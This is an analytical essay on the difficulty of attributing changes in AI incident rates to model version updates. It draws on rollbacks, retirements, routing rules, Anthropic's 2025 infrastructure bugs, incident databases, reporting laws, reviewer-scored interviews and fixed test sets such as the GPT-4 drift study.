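Companies make most emergency rollbacks in response to the same counts that an investigator would want to analyse. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI had intended the snapshot to improve response length. If responses got longer, the monitoring software had more text to flag in each one, so the count could have risen without the model becoming more harmful per sentence. Counting flags per thousand words as well as per response would help to distinguish the effect of longer responses from that of more harmful text. OpenAI published neither the size of the increase nor the count after the rollback.

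Retirement is less exposed to this bias, since the provider usually sets the date long before it could know about a bad week at any one deployer. It also forces a switch on people who had avoided every earlier chance to make one. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. GPT-4o had stopped being the default long before then, so the remaining users were mostly people who had sought it out. A change in their incident rate would be weak evidence about the average user, but it could matter a great deal if the people most attached to an old model are also the most vulnerable to it. The two weeks' notice also gave them time to leave or change how they used the product before the switch.

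Some retirements switch the model in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. The user, the subject and the earlier history stayed the same, so comparing a conversation before and after the switch controls for far more than comparing different groups of users. However, the history still contained GPT-5.1's answers, and the new model may have imitated them. Conversations that began after the switch would not have that problem.

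Users exempt from a model's retirement can serve as a comparison group. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left its API, the service through which deployers connect their own software, unchanged. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an exemption from the withdrawal of GPT-5.6 models on 23 December 2026 for workspaces that must process their data in the United Arab Emirates, which will keep GPT-5.6 Terra for now. This exemption is useful for comparison because the location of data processing is unrelated to how often a chatbot causes harm. However, the exempt workspaces are probably few, and they may differ from others in language and type of business.

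### Deployers that migrate on their own schedule

API customers usually choose when to switch models, up to a deadline. Educative's *The final countdown for Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) reports that on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to lose public extended access on 1 December 2025 and reach end of life in March 2026. Switch dates spread over months suit the staggered methods of Callaway and Sant'Anna. But deployers that switch early may be the ones with the staff to test properly, and those that switch in the last week may be rushing, so a higher incident rate among late switchers could come from haste rather than the new model.

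Deployers often cannot change the weights alone. In its guide for customers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recommended new prompts to suit the model's more concise style and listed a required change to the sampling settings for those coming from Sonnet 3.7. From Sonnet 4.6 onwards, according to Anthropic's later guide, the API returns an error if the deployer writes the opening words of the model's reply, a common way to control its format. A deployer that relied on this has to change its harness when it changes the model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises, "Do not perform a blind model-string replacement". This is sensible engineering, but it makes the effect of the weights harder to isolate.

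One deployer's migration from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5 shows how much a single case can establish. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* relays the story of a team whose system turned plain-language questions from analysts and account managers into structured requests to a reporting service. The team had started on Claude 3.5 and moved to 3.7 and then 4.0 without trouble. After the move to 4.5, the model began putting data that belonged in the request body into the description field. Some reports then used the wrong filters, some users got needless clarifying questions, and downstream software failed. A "meaningful percentage of requests" changed, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude 4.5 folded post_body into description, breaking JSON contracts and reports*, which gives no figure.

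Even without a comparison group, this is fairly strong evidence that the new version was a cause. The fault was specific and began with the upgrade, and an advertising campaign or an influx of new customers would not move data from one field to another. The two uneventful upgrades also make it less likely that upgrading itself caused the fault. But the weights were not necessarily the only cause. The system depended on the model to keep to a format, and a check that rejected malformed requests would have stopped the bad reports whichever model wrote them.

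The team then went back to 4.0, but it had added integrations since the upgrade and had to requalify everything against the older model. A reversal estimate assumes that the old version returns to the same system, and the new integrations violated that assumption. If errors had persisted after the rollback, an integration that had never been used with 4.0 could have caused them, and the estimate would have understated 4.5's effect.

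### Claude's misrouted requests in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, a bug in Anthropic's routing began sending some users' requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and tokens are words and word fragments. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, and the share affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach every platform until 18 September.

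Two other bugs overlapped with the routing error. On 25 August Anthropic put a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining bug lay in the sampling code, which picks each token from the most probable candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the single most probable token. The compiler ran some steps at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when they deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in approximate top-k,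 a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic confirmed the sampling bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic, although its engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Because the three faults affected different models on different dates, an investigator with Anthropic's logs could study each one separately:

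| Traffic on Anthropic's own API | Known faults |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, 5 to 24 August | Routing error |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August | Output corruption |
| Haiku 3.5, 26 August to 4 September | Sampling bug |
| Sonnet 4, 26 August to 2 September | Routing error, output corruption and possibly the sampling bug |

Other platforms provide a comparison group. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and neither platform had the other two bugs. If complaints per Sonnet 4 session had risen on Anthropic's API but not on Vertex AI, rumour and changing expectations would be weaker explanations for the rise. They would still be possible, because Vertex AI's customers may be slower to complain in public.

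The 29 August change also raised the share of misrouted requests about twentyfold, from 0.8% to a peak of 16%. If a misrouted request fails 5 percentage points more often than a normal one, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.8 points at the peak but only 0.04 points before the change, which would be very hard to notice. That small effect is one plausible reason the early reports looked like ordinary complaints to Anthropic.

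Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation probably went there too. This makes the sample look larger than it is. If every conversation has 20 requests and all of them go to the same server, 1,000 misrouted requests represent only 50 separate assignments.

Comparing people affected by the error with people who weren't is also a mistake, because heavy users are more likely to be affected and have more occasions for something to go wrong on any server. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each new conversation has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who starts one conversation has a 0.8% chance of exposure and someone who starts 50 has a 33% chance. Comparing conversations by which kind of server received their first request would avoid this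 problem, provided that the content of short requests didn't affect whether they were misrouted. The postmortem doesn't explain what determined which short requests were misrouted.

None of this was a planned change of model. Customers asked for Sonnet 4, the name stayed the same, and Anthropic attributed all the problems to infrastructure. The sampling and corruption bugs were clearly in the serving stack, because they altered how the servers turned a model's probabilities into text. The routing error is harder to classify. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the long-context servers ran a differently trained model. If so, the misrouted users also got different weights, and the incident was partly an accidental test of a new version. But this is an outsider's guess, and Anthropic's description of the servers mentions only their configuration.

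### Routers that sort requests by content

Claude's routing error was an accident, but many products send requests to different models on purpose. GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included measured correctness, when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions handled their requests. Fortune (2025) described documentation that listed five variants of GPT-5 in all.

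Weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Some GPT-4o users then noticed their chats going to a model labelled `gpt-5-chat-safety`, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

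This kind of rule makes the models' raw incident rates almost useless for comparing them. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 conversations are sensitive, and the reasoning model halves the risk in those. The router sends 90% of the sensitive conversations to the reasoning model and everything else to the fast model.

| Model and type of conversation | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
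| Fast model, ordinary | 90,000 | 90 | 1 |
| Fast model, sensitive but missed by the router | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Reasoning model, sensitive | 9,000 | 180 | 20 |

The fast model has 130 incidents in 91,000 conversations, or 1.4 per 1,000, and the reasoning model has 20 per 1,000. The reasoning model is safer but looks 14 times as dangerous because the router sends it the riskier conversations. Comparing only sensitive conversations gives the right answer in this example, with 40 incidents per 1,000 for the fast model and 20 for the reasoning model, but this works only if the sensitive conversations the router misses are as risky as the ones it catches. In practice, a router probably misses the people whose distress is hardest to detect, and they may be in more or less danger than average.

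A better comparison takes all conversations before and after the router's introduction. The fast model alone would have had 490 incidents, while the two models with the router have 310, a fall of 37%. This measures the effect of the whole routing rule, including the conversations it fails to flag, which is often what a regulator or deployer wants to know. To isolate the difference between the models, the provider could send a small random sample of the flagged conversations to the fast model, but this would deny some people in acute distress the answer the provider believes is safer.

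Switching models within a conversation also makes attribution harder. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that safety routing worked message by message and was temporary. A harmful exchange that built up over 40 messages might then contain 35 from GPT-4o and five from GPT-5. Because GPT-5 would be responding to a conversation that GPT-4o had shaped, assigning the incident to whichever model wrote the last message would be arbitrary.

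OpenAI has changed its routing rules repeatedly, and each change is a possible natural experiment with its own complications. The router failed for part of GPT-5's launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that this made the model seem "way dumber". The failure changed which model answered for reasons unrelated to what people asked. But Altman announced changes to the router's decision boundary in the same post, so the next day's recovery combined a repair with a new rule.

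On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to distress and began routing sensitive conversations to it rather than to a reasoning model. Later that month, OpenAI reported that undesired responses in mental-health conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 percent. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* describes an update that combined a new default model with safer routing, more crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. The reduction may well be real, but because these changes were combined, this evidence is not enough to attribute it to the new weights.

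The change of 11 December 2025 offers a better comparison. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to reasoning models. Paid users kept the feature. Free and Go users also moved to GPT-5.2 Instant, so a before-and-after comparison of those users alone would combine the effects of the new model and the loss of the router. Subtracting the change among paid users would remove the new model's effect if both groups moved to it at the same time and it affected them equally.

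Since then, users have gained more control over the choice. In March 2026 automatic switching became an option in a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much thought ChatGPT puts into an answer, and gave free users a "Think" button. People presumably press it for harder questions, so the bias remains even without software sorting the requests.

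Routing rules that ignore a message's content are much more useful to an investigator. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, a paying user who had sent 3,000 messages in a week to GPT-5 Thinking moved automatically to a smaller model. An investigator can compare the messages just before and just after that limit using a regression discontinuity design, since they come from the same person in the same week. But few people send 3,000 messages a week, and some may save their hard questions until the limit resets.

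Outages can also move traffic regardless of its content. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, because the model's supplier was returning errors. The errors were unrelated to any particular programmer's task, but they interrupted some responses, and an agent that stops halfway through changing a database can do damage whichever model it is using.

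### Who can see which version answered

The provider normally holds the assignment logs, but its staff may not be able to use them. Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but slowed the search for the three bugs. Its tests before release, including a trial on a small "canary" group, had not caught the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

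The public learns less, and learns it later. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, gave dates for the routing error and called the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests small. Anthropic disclosed the 16% peak in its postmortem eight days later. An earlier notice, copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), dated the Opus 4.1 degradation from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. A deployer with timestamped logs could compare its failures inside and outside those 56 hours, but it wouldn't know which requests the fault had affected, so its figure for that window would average affected and unaffected responses.

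Deployers and users can sometimes check which model replied. In February 2026 a programmer who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found GPT-5.2 named in the response. The programmer posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI switches to the less capable GPT-5.2 for requests that it considers a high cybersecurity risk, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*. A deployer that records only the model it asked for would blame GPT-5.3-Codex for GPT-5.2's mistakes, which would be concentrated in security work.

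Recording the model named in each response solves that problem but doesn't solve all the others. Anthropic's long-context servers were answering requests for Sonnet 4, and if their responses carried that name, a customer's log would have looked the same whichever server replied. An investigator would need the provider's record of which group of servers handled each request and why.

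## Incident records, exposure and reporting

Server logs can show which version answered a request, but the comparison also needs a record of the harm. This record should include the date of each incident and the version involved. The comparison also requires a measure of each version's exposure, the amount of use over which its incidents occurred.

Which version has the higher incident rate can depend on how much each was used. Suppose two versions of a chatbot run side by side for a month, and a database lists 28 incidents under the old one and 12 under the new one. The new version's incident rate was 1.7 times the old version's if it handled 20% of the sessions, but about a third lower if it handled 40%. The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If the new version doubles the number of messages per conversation, incidents per conversation could double while incidents per message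 stay the same.

### What the public records leave out

The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm, and its editors write one record for each event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists the fields as title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, implicated systems and an optional note. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news articles and uses language models to pick out the relevant ones (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the AI Incident Database's reports, so it has the same gaps.

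The OECD's common reporting framework is a list of 29 questions that governments could adopt. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Record | Date of incident | Model version | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, sometimes a substitute such as a lawsuit's date | No separate field; product or model name if known | No |
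| OECD monitor | Yes | No | No |
| MIT tracker | From the AI Incident Database | No | No |
| OECD common framework | Optional | Optional | Optional, in broad bands |
| SB 53 report | Required | Not required | Not required |

A typical system entry in the AI Incident Database is "ChatGPT", paired with a class such as "chatbots". Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. A system can also change over a much shorter period while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did. Some older records name no system, and editors who change them for another reason don't have to add one.

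If an incident record doesn't include the model version, an investigator has to infer it from the date. This works when everyone switches on the same day, but if the rollout is staged or a router splits traffic between versions, the investigator will assign some incidents to the wrong version. These errors usually make the difference between versions look smaller than it is. Suppose the old version caused 50 incidents and the new one 100, with equal exposure. If a fifth of each group is assigned to the wrong version, the counts become 60 and 90, and the rate ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

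The OECD framework includes a question about the system's name and version, but Perset and colleagues made only seven of the 29 questions mandatory, and the questions about version and date are both optional. The closest question to exposure is about how widely the system is deployed, with answers ranging from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. ChatGPT would be in the widest band before and after any update, so the answer can't serve as the denominator of an incident rate. A more useful optional question is about how to reproduce the incident, since the answer would let someone try the same steps on another version.

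A version field would help only if the people filling it in knew the model version. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about causes and technical details as unavoidable in incident reporting. Many failures also never enter the database, because editors normally exclude degraded performance and false answers that have no consequences. Under those rules, most of the bad answers caused by Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 would not count as incidents.

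### Reports that the law requires

Companies know more than journalists about what they were running, so mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for when the incident started and ended, when someone detected it, when the manufacturer realised it was reportable, and when the manufacturer submitted the report. An authority could use these dates to measure reporting delays directly. The form also has a section for data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. A version number would fit naturally in that section.

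In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission said it expected the AI Act's reporting rules to apply from August 2026. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A separate EU template covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act requires their providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the corrective measure was a rollback, an investigator could use its date as the start of a reversal.

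California requires less detail in incident reports. Counsel Stack reproduces the four items in an SB 53 report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could include the model version in the description but doesn't have to. The law also covers only very serious events. The definition in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights, and an incident involving bad advice about refunds would fall far outside it.

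Incident reports submitted to California are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year (McGuireWoods, 2025). An annual total can't be split into incidents from before and after a model update that year.

### How the chance of being reported changes the count

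Every one of these records counts reported incidents, which depend on how much harm occurs and how much of it people report:

reported incidents = exposure × true incident rate × chance of being reported

Zhang and Esposito use nearly the same equation for customer complaints but add a term for random noise. If the press covers a model's launch heavily, users and journalists may start looking for failures they would previously have ignored.

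| | Month before launch | Month after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True incidents | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of being reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 8 | 16 |

Reports double from 8 to 16 even though the amount of harm doesn't change. If the new model had halved the harm, the count would have stayed at 8, hiding the improvement. Dividing by sessions doesn't correct for this, because exposure was the same in both months.

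Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database, so a change at either step alters the count. Attention also varies by subject. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention relative to others, some lose it, and some come and go.

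Better reporting can explain only a limited increase in recorded incidents, because the chance that an incident is reported can't exceed 100%. If people already reported at least half of the incidents before a launch, reporting alone can at most double the count. This could be a useful bound for deaths, which are hard to overlook. For bad advice from a chatbot, the chance of a report before the launch may be one in a thousand, so almost any increase in reports could come from more attention.

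A comparison group helps if public attention affects reporting about both groups equally. A general scare about chatbots would probably raise reports about old and new versions alike, but headlines about one new model would mostly raise reports about that model. Counting complaints about damaged parcels, as a check for other changes, wouldn't detect that uneven increase either, because the headlines wouldn't affect how often people complain about parcels.

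Groups can also differ permanently in the share of incidents they report. African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Suppose true incidents rise from 100 to 150 in each of two regions, but one region reports 20% of them and the other 2%. Reported incidents then rise from 20 to 30 in the first region and from 2 to 3 in the second. The first increase is larger by 9 incidents, which an investigator might wrongly blame on a model used only in that region. Both counts grow by a factor of 1.5, so comparing ratios avoids the problem as long as each region's chance of reporting an incident stays constant.

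### Late reports and wrong dates

Incidents that people eventually report may still be missing from the database when an investigator checks it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years. A newly launched model therefore tends to look safer than it is.

Suppose people will eventually report 40 incidents from the old version's last month and 60 from the new version's first month. When the new version's first month ends, 90% of the old version's 40 reports have arrived, but only half of the new version's 60. Incidents then appear to fall from 36 to 30, although the complete counts will show a 50% increase.

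One remedy is to count only reports that arrive within, say, 30 days of the incident in both periods. Another is to divide each count by the share of reports that normally arrive in the time available, which here gives 40 and 60 again. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of the database's reporting lags that could help estimate this share. Both remedies assume that the delay hasn't changed. A much-publicised launch may make people report sooner, and then even a comparison of 30-day counts would exaggerate the new model's harm. Legal deadlines only partly standardise the delay. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

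The recorded date can also place an incident on the wrong side of a version change. Editors of the AI Incident Database prefer the date of the event or of the first harm. If they can't establish either, Atherton and McGregor allow the date of a lawsuit, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source. If an editor dated a June 2025 incident by a lawsuit filed that November, the incident would appear to have happened after GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT in August. Evidence from closer to the event, such as the user's own forum posts, could provide a better date.

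### When the classification changes

An incident count can jump because someone changed the rules or software for deciding what to count. Until November 2024, the OECD monitor used traditional machine learning to find incidents. Since then, GPT-4o mini has filtered out news events that seem unrelated, GPT-4o has classified the rest, and o3-mini has written the summaries and helped to merge duplicates. The OECD said it was relabelling older records by the same method. An investigator who downloaded the data during the relabelling could find a break in the series caused by the change in method rather than by any deployed chatbot.

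Small changes in a classifier can change the incident count substantially because most of the events it processes are not incidents or hazards. According to the OECD, the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and finds around 10 incidents or hazards (the same page elsewhere gives 30). If 10 of those 1,000 are genuine and the classifier catches them all but also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others, the daily count is about 11. If an update raises that error rate to 1%, the count rises to about 20. The OECD names the models but not the snapshots, so an outsider can't tell whether the same weights classified every event.

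The monitor may also count a failure several times if news coverage lasts for weeks. It attaches articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Failures of newly launched models probably get more of this prolonged coverage.

MIT's tracker uses Claude Sonnet 4 to classify incidents, and in June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared it with seven possible replacements. Two experts first labelled ten incidents independently. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then agreed on a joint set of labels for testing the models. For legal risk levels under the EU AI Act, four of the eight models, including Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but upgrading the tracker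 to Sonnet 4.6 might well have made its risk-level labels worse. With clearer instructions, another candidate, Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts as well as they had agreed with each other.

The team plans to reclassify every report with its new model and prompt. This is better than switching partway through, because the same classifier will have labelled all the incidents, whatever their date. Investigators should still avoid combining data downloaded before the reclassification with data downloaded after it.

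Human editors change their methods too. Version 2 of the AI Incident Database's guide took effect on 1 October 2026, six days before GPT-6 began rolling out in ChatGPT. It clarified that a deceptive campaign and one event within it can each have their own record, and it expanded the standard labels for systems such as AI agents. Some of these changes documented what editors already did, so their effect on incident counts may be small. Atherton and McGregor also caution that merging duplicate names can change a company's total without any new incident, and they advise researchers to record the date of their data.

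### Scoring a sample of interviews

A company that reviews a sample of sessions can find problems without waiting for complaints. Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 live video job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Between 26 March and 24 August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. They scored each interview on nine groups of items, including delays, audio quality and conversation structure, and flagged critical failures such as lost data or a dropped session. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index.

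This makes the measurement depend on the reviewers' strictness instead of users' willingness to complain. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. When the two scored the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which pulled the average down by about 0.34. The index had risen by 0.48 since 9 May after adjustment for the reviewers, compared with only 0.13 for the raw average.

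Zhang and Esposito separated the two effects with a simple model:

score = state of the agent in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

A and B scored the same agent within each batch, so the gap between their scores measures their difference in severity. Since A scored every batch, the change in A's scores over time measures the change in the agent. Across the whole study, the unadjusted index barely moved, while the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August. A's scores alone showed a similar rise, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment for B. It holds only if A's standards stayed the same and the interviews stayed comparable. The mix of interviews did change, with the share for software jobs rising from 17% in March to 27% in May.

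B was stricter than A on the index but more lenient on critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%. Introducing B therefore hid part of the improvement in the index and exaggerated the fall in critical failures. The adjusted failure rate rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5%.

Even consistent reviewers can miss a problem that their form doesn't cover. On a channel for testing changes before release, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine scores barely moved. An investigator who relied only on the index would have missed that regression.

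#### Three deploys and a placebo date

The firm made three relevant changes to the production agent during the study. For each one, Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before it with the two after. They used 23 April, the date of a vendor's launch, as a placebo date.

| Date | What changed in production | Change in index (standard deviations) | Change in critical failures (percentage points) |
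|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | New voice-model alias, rewritten speech component, large prompt rewrite | +0.20 | +4.7 |
| 23 April (placebo) | Nothing | +0.02 | +4.0 |
| 16 July | Next voice model, regional routing, shorter prompts | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| 29 July | Reconnection timeout, question tracker, other development work | +0.12 | −0.7 |

The index passes the placebo test, since it hardly moved on 23 April. The critical-failure figure is harder to interpret because the placebo comparison shares two batches with the 12 April comparison. Vendor launches on 7 and 9 July were unusable as placebo dates because every batch around them was also in the 16 July deploy comparison.

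The 2,611 interviews also provide much less evidence than 2,611 independent observations would. Treating every recording as independent gives the April rise in the index a p-value of 0.008. If recordings in the same batch are correlated, the comparison has only four independent observations and the p-value is 0.29.

More data would not isolate the model's effect in April, because every interview after the deploy had the new model alias, speech component and prompt together. The data can therefore estimate only the combined effect:

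effect of model + effect of speech component + effect of prompt = +0.20

This equation holds if the model contributed +0.20 and the other parts nothing. It holds equally well if the model made things worse by 0.20 and the other parts improved them by 0.40. (The parts may also have affected each other, which would make even this split too simple.)

Over the study, 73% of critical failures involved audio and video going out of sync, which the speech component may have caused. But a recording fault could have caused some of them, because a second recording could overwrite the first when a candidate reconnected. To isolate the model's effect, the firm could have run the new alias with the old prompt and speech component in a random share of interviews.

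#### Changes between deploys

The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last production deploy. An investigator who picked late May as a placebo date would have found a larger "effect" than that of any real deploy. Zhang and Esposito suggest three possible causes, which they can't distinguish with their data: a change missing from the firm's log, a vendor update that left the model name unchanged, or a shift in the kinds of interviews.

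They used changes between logged deploys to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. After about five weeks without a new evaluation (interval 1 to 21 weeks), the uncertainty about the agent would be as large as the change measured in April. Once they allowed for the late-May jump, the remaining data were consistent with no drift. Evaluations therefore probably don't go out of date gradually, but the jump shows that it is risky to assume nothing changed just because the log is empty.

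Support tickets provided a second outcome that didn't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, the firm received an average of 46 tickets a day from candidates about interviews and 312 a day about technical issues. The number of interview tickets rose slightly, but their ratio to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the number per interview fell by 7% a month. This agrees with the improvement in the index, although the two trends could have different causes.

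Ticket counts also depend on who complains. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito think candidates without a contact at the firm may complain more readily, in which case the true improvement was larger than the tickets indicate. The ticket dashboard opened on 4 May, three weeks after the April deploy, so it cannot be used to compare tickets before and after that deploy, which had the largest measured effect.

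## Repeating a fixed set of tests over time

When Zhang and Esposito's reviewers scored live interviews, a change in the scores could come from the candidates as well as from the agent. A fixed test set avoids this because every version gets the same questions under the same settings. It also produces a result without anyone being harmed or filing a complaint. If a deployer runs the test every Monday and the score drops between 8 June and 15 June, something about the system changed that week, even if the provider announced nothing.

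### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

The best-known early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks, including mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, writing code, a medical licensing exam and visual puzzles. They kept the default system prompt and set the models to answer with little randomness.

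The largest changes were in mathematics. One task was to say whether a number is prime or composite, and another was to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
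| Prime or composite, with a request for the answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Happy numbers, with a request to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes fell by 32.9 percentage points in three months when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2023 that results like this confuse a change in behaviour with a loss of ability, and the figures largely support them. The June snapshot usually answered without the requested reasoning, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt asked only for the answer, the gap between the two snapshots was 8.6 percentage points.

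The June snapshot also called nearly every number composite. Half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, so this habit alone gave it a score of about 50%. It got almost all of the composites right but only about 2% of the primes, so its score would have collapsed on a test of only primes and been nearly perfect on a test of only composites.

Part of GPT-3.5's improvement also came from a change in the order of its responses. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, which counted as a wrong answer. By June it usually reasoned first. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code. Chen and colleagues counted code as correct only if it ran as written, so a correct program with stray formatting around it would fail.

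An investigator shouldn't dismiss such changes just because the model still has the ability. If a deployer's software runs the model's code automatically, stray formatting will make that code fail just as surely as a bad algorithm would. But a new prompt or a small script may fix a formatting problem, and is much less likely to restore a lost ability.

### Answers that get worse while the average improves

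A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and the two together determine the change in the average:

change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

Suppose the support chatbot's test set has 1,000 questions. The old version answers 850 correctly and the new one 880, with 70 positive flips and 40 negative flips. Accuracy has improved by 3 percentage points, but customers can no longer rely on the chatbot for 40 questions it answered correctly last week.

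GPT-3.5's results on happy numbers show that this happens in practice. Its accuracy rose by nearly 18 points, while 77.2% of its answers changed. It can therefore have answered at most 22.8% of the questions correctly both times. Since the March snapshot got 30.6% right, at least 7.8% of the questions, or 39 out of 500, were negative flips.

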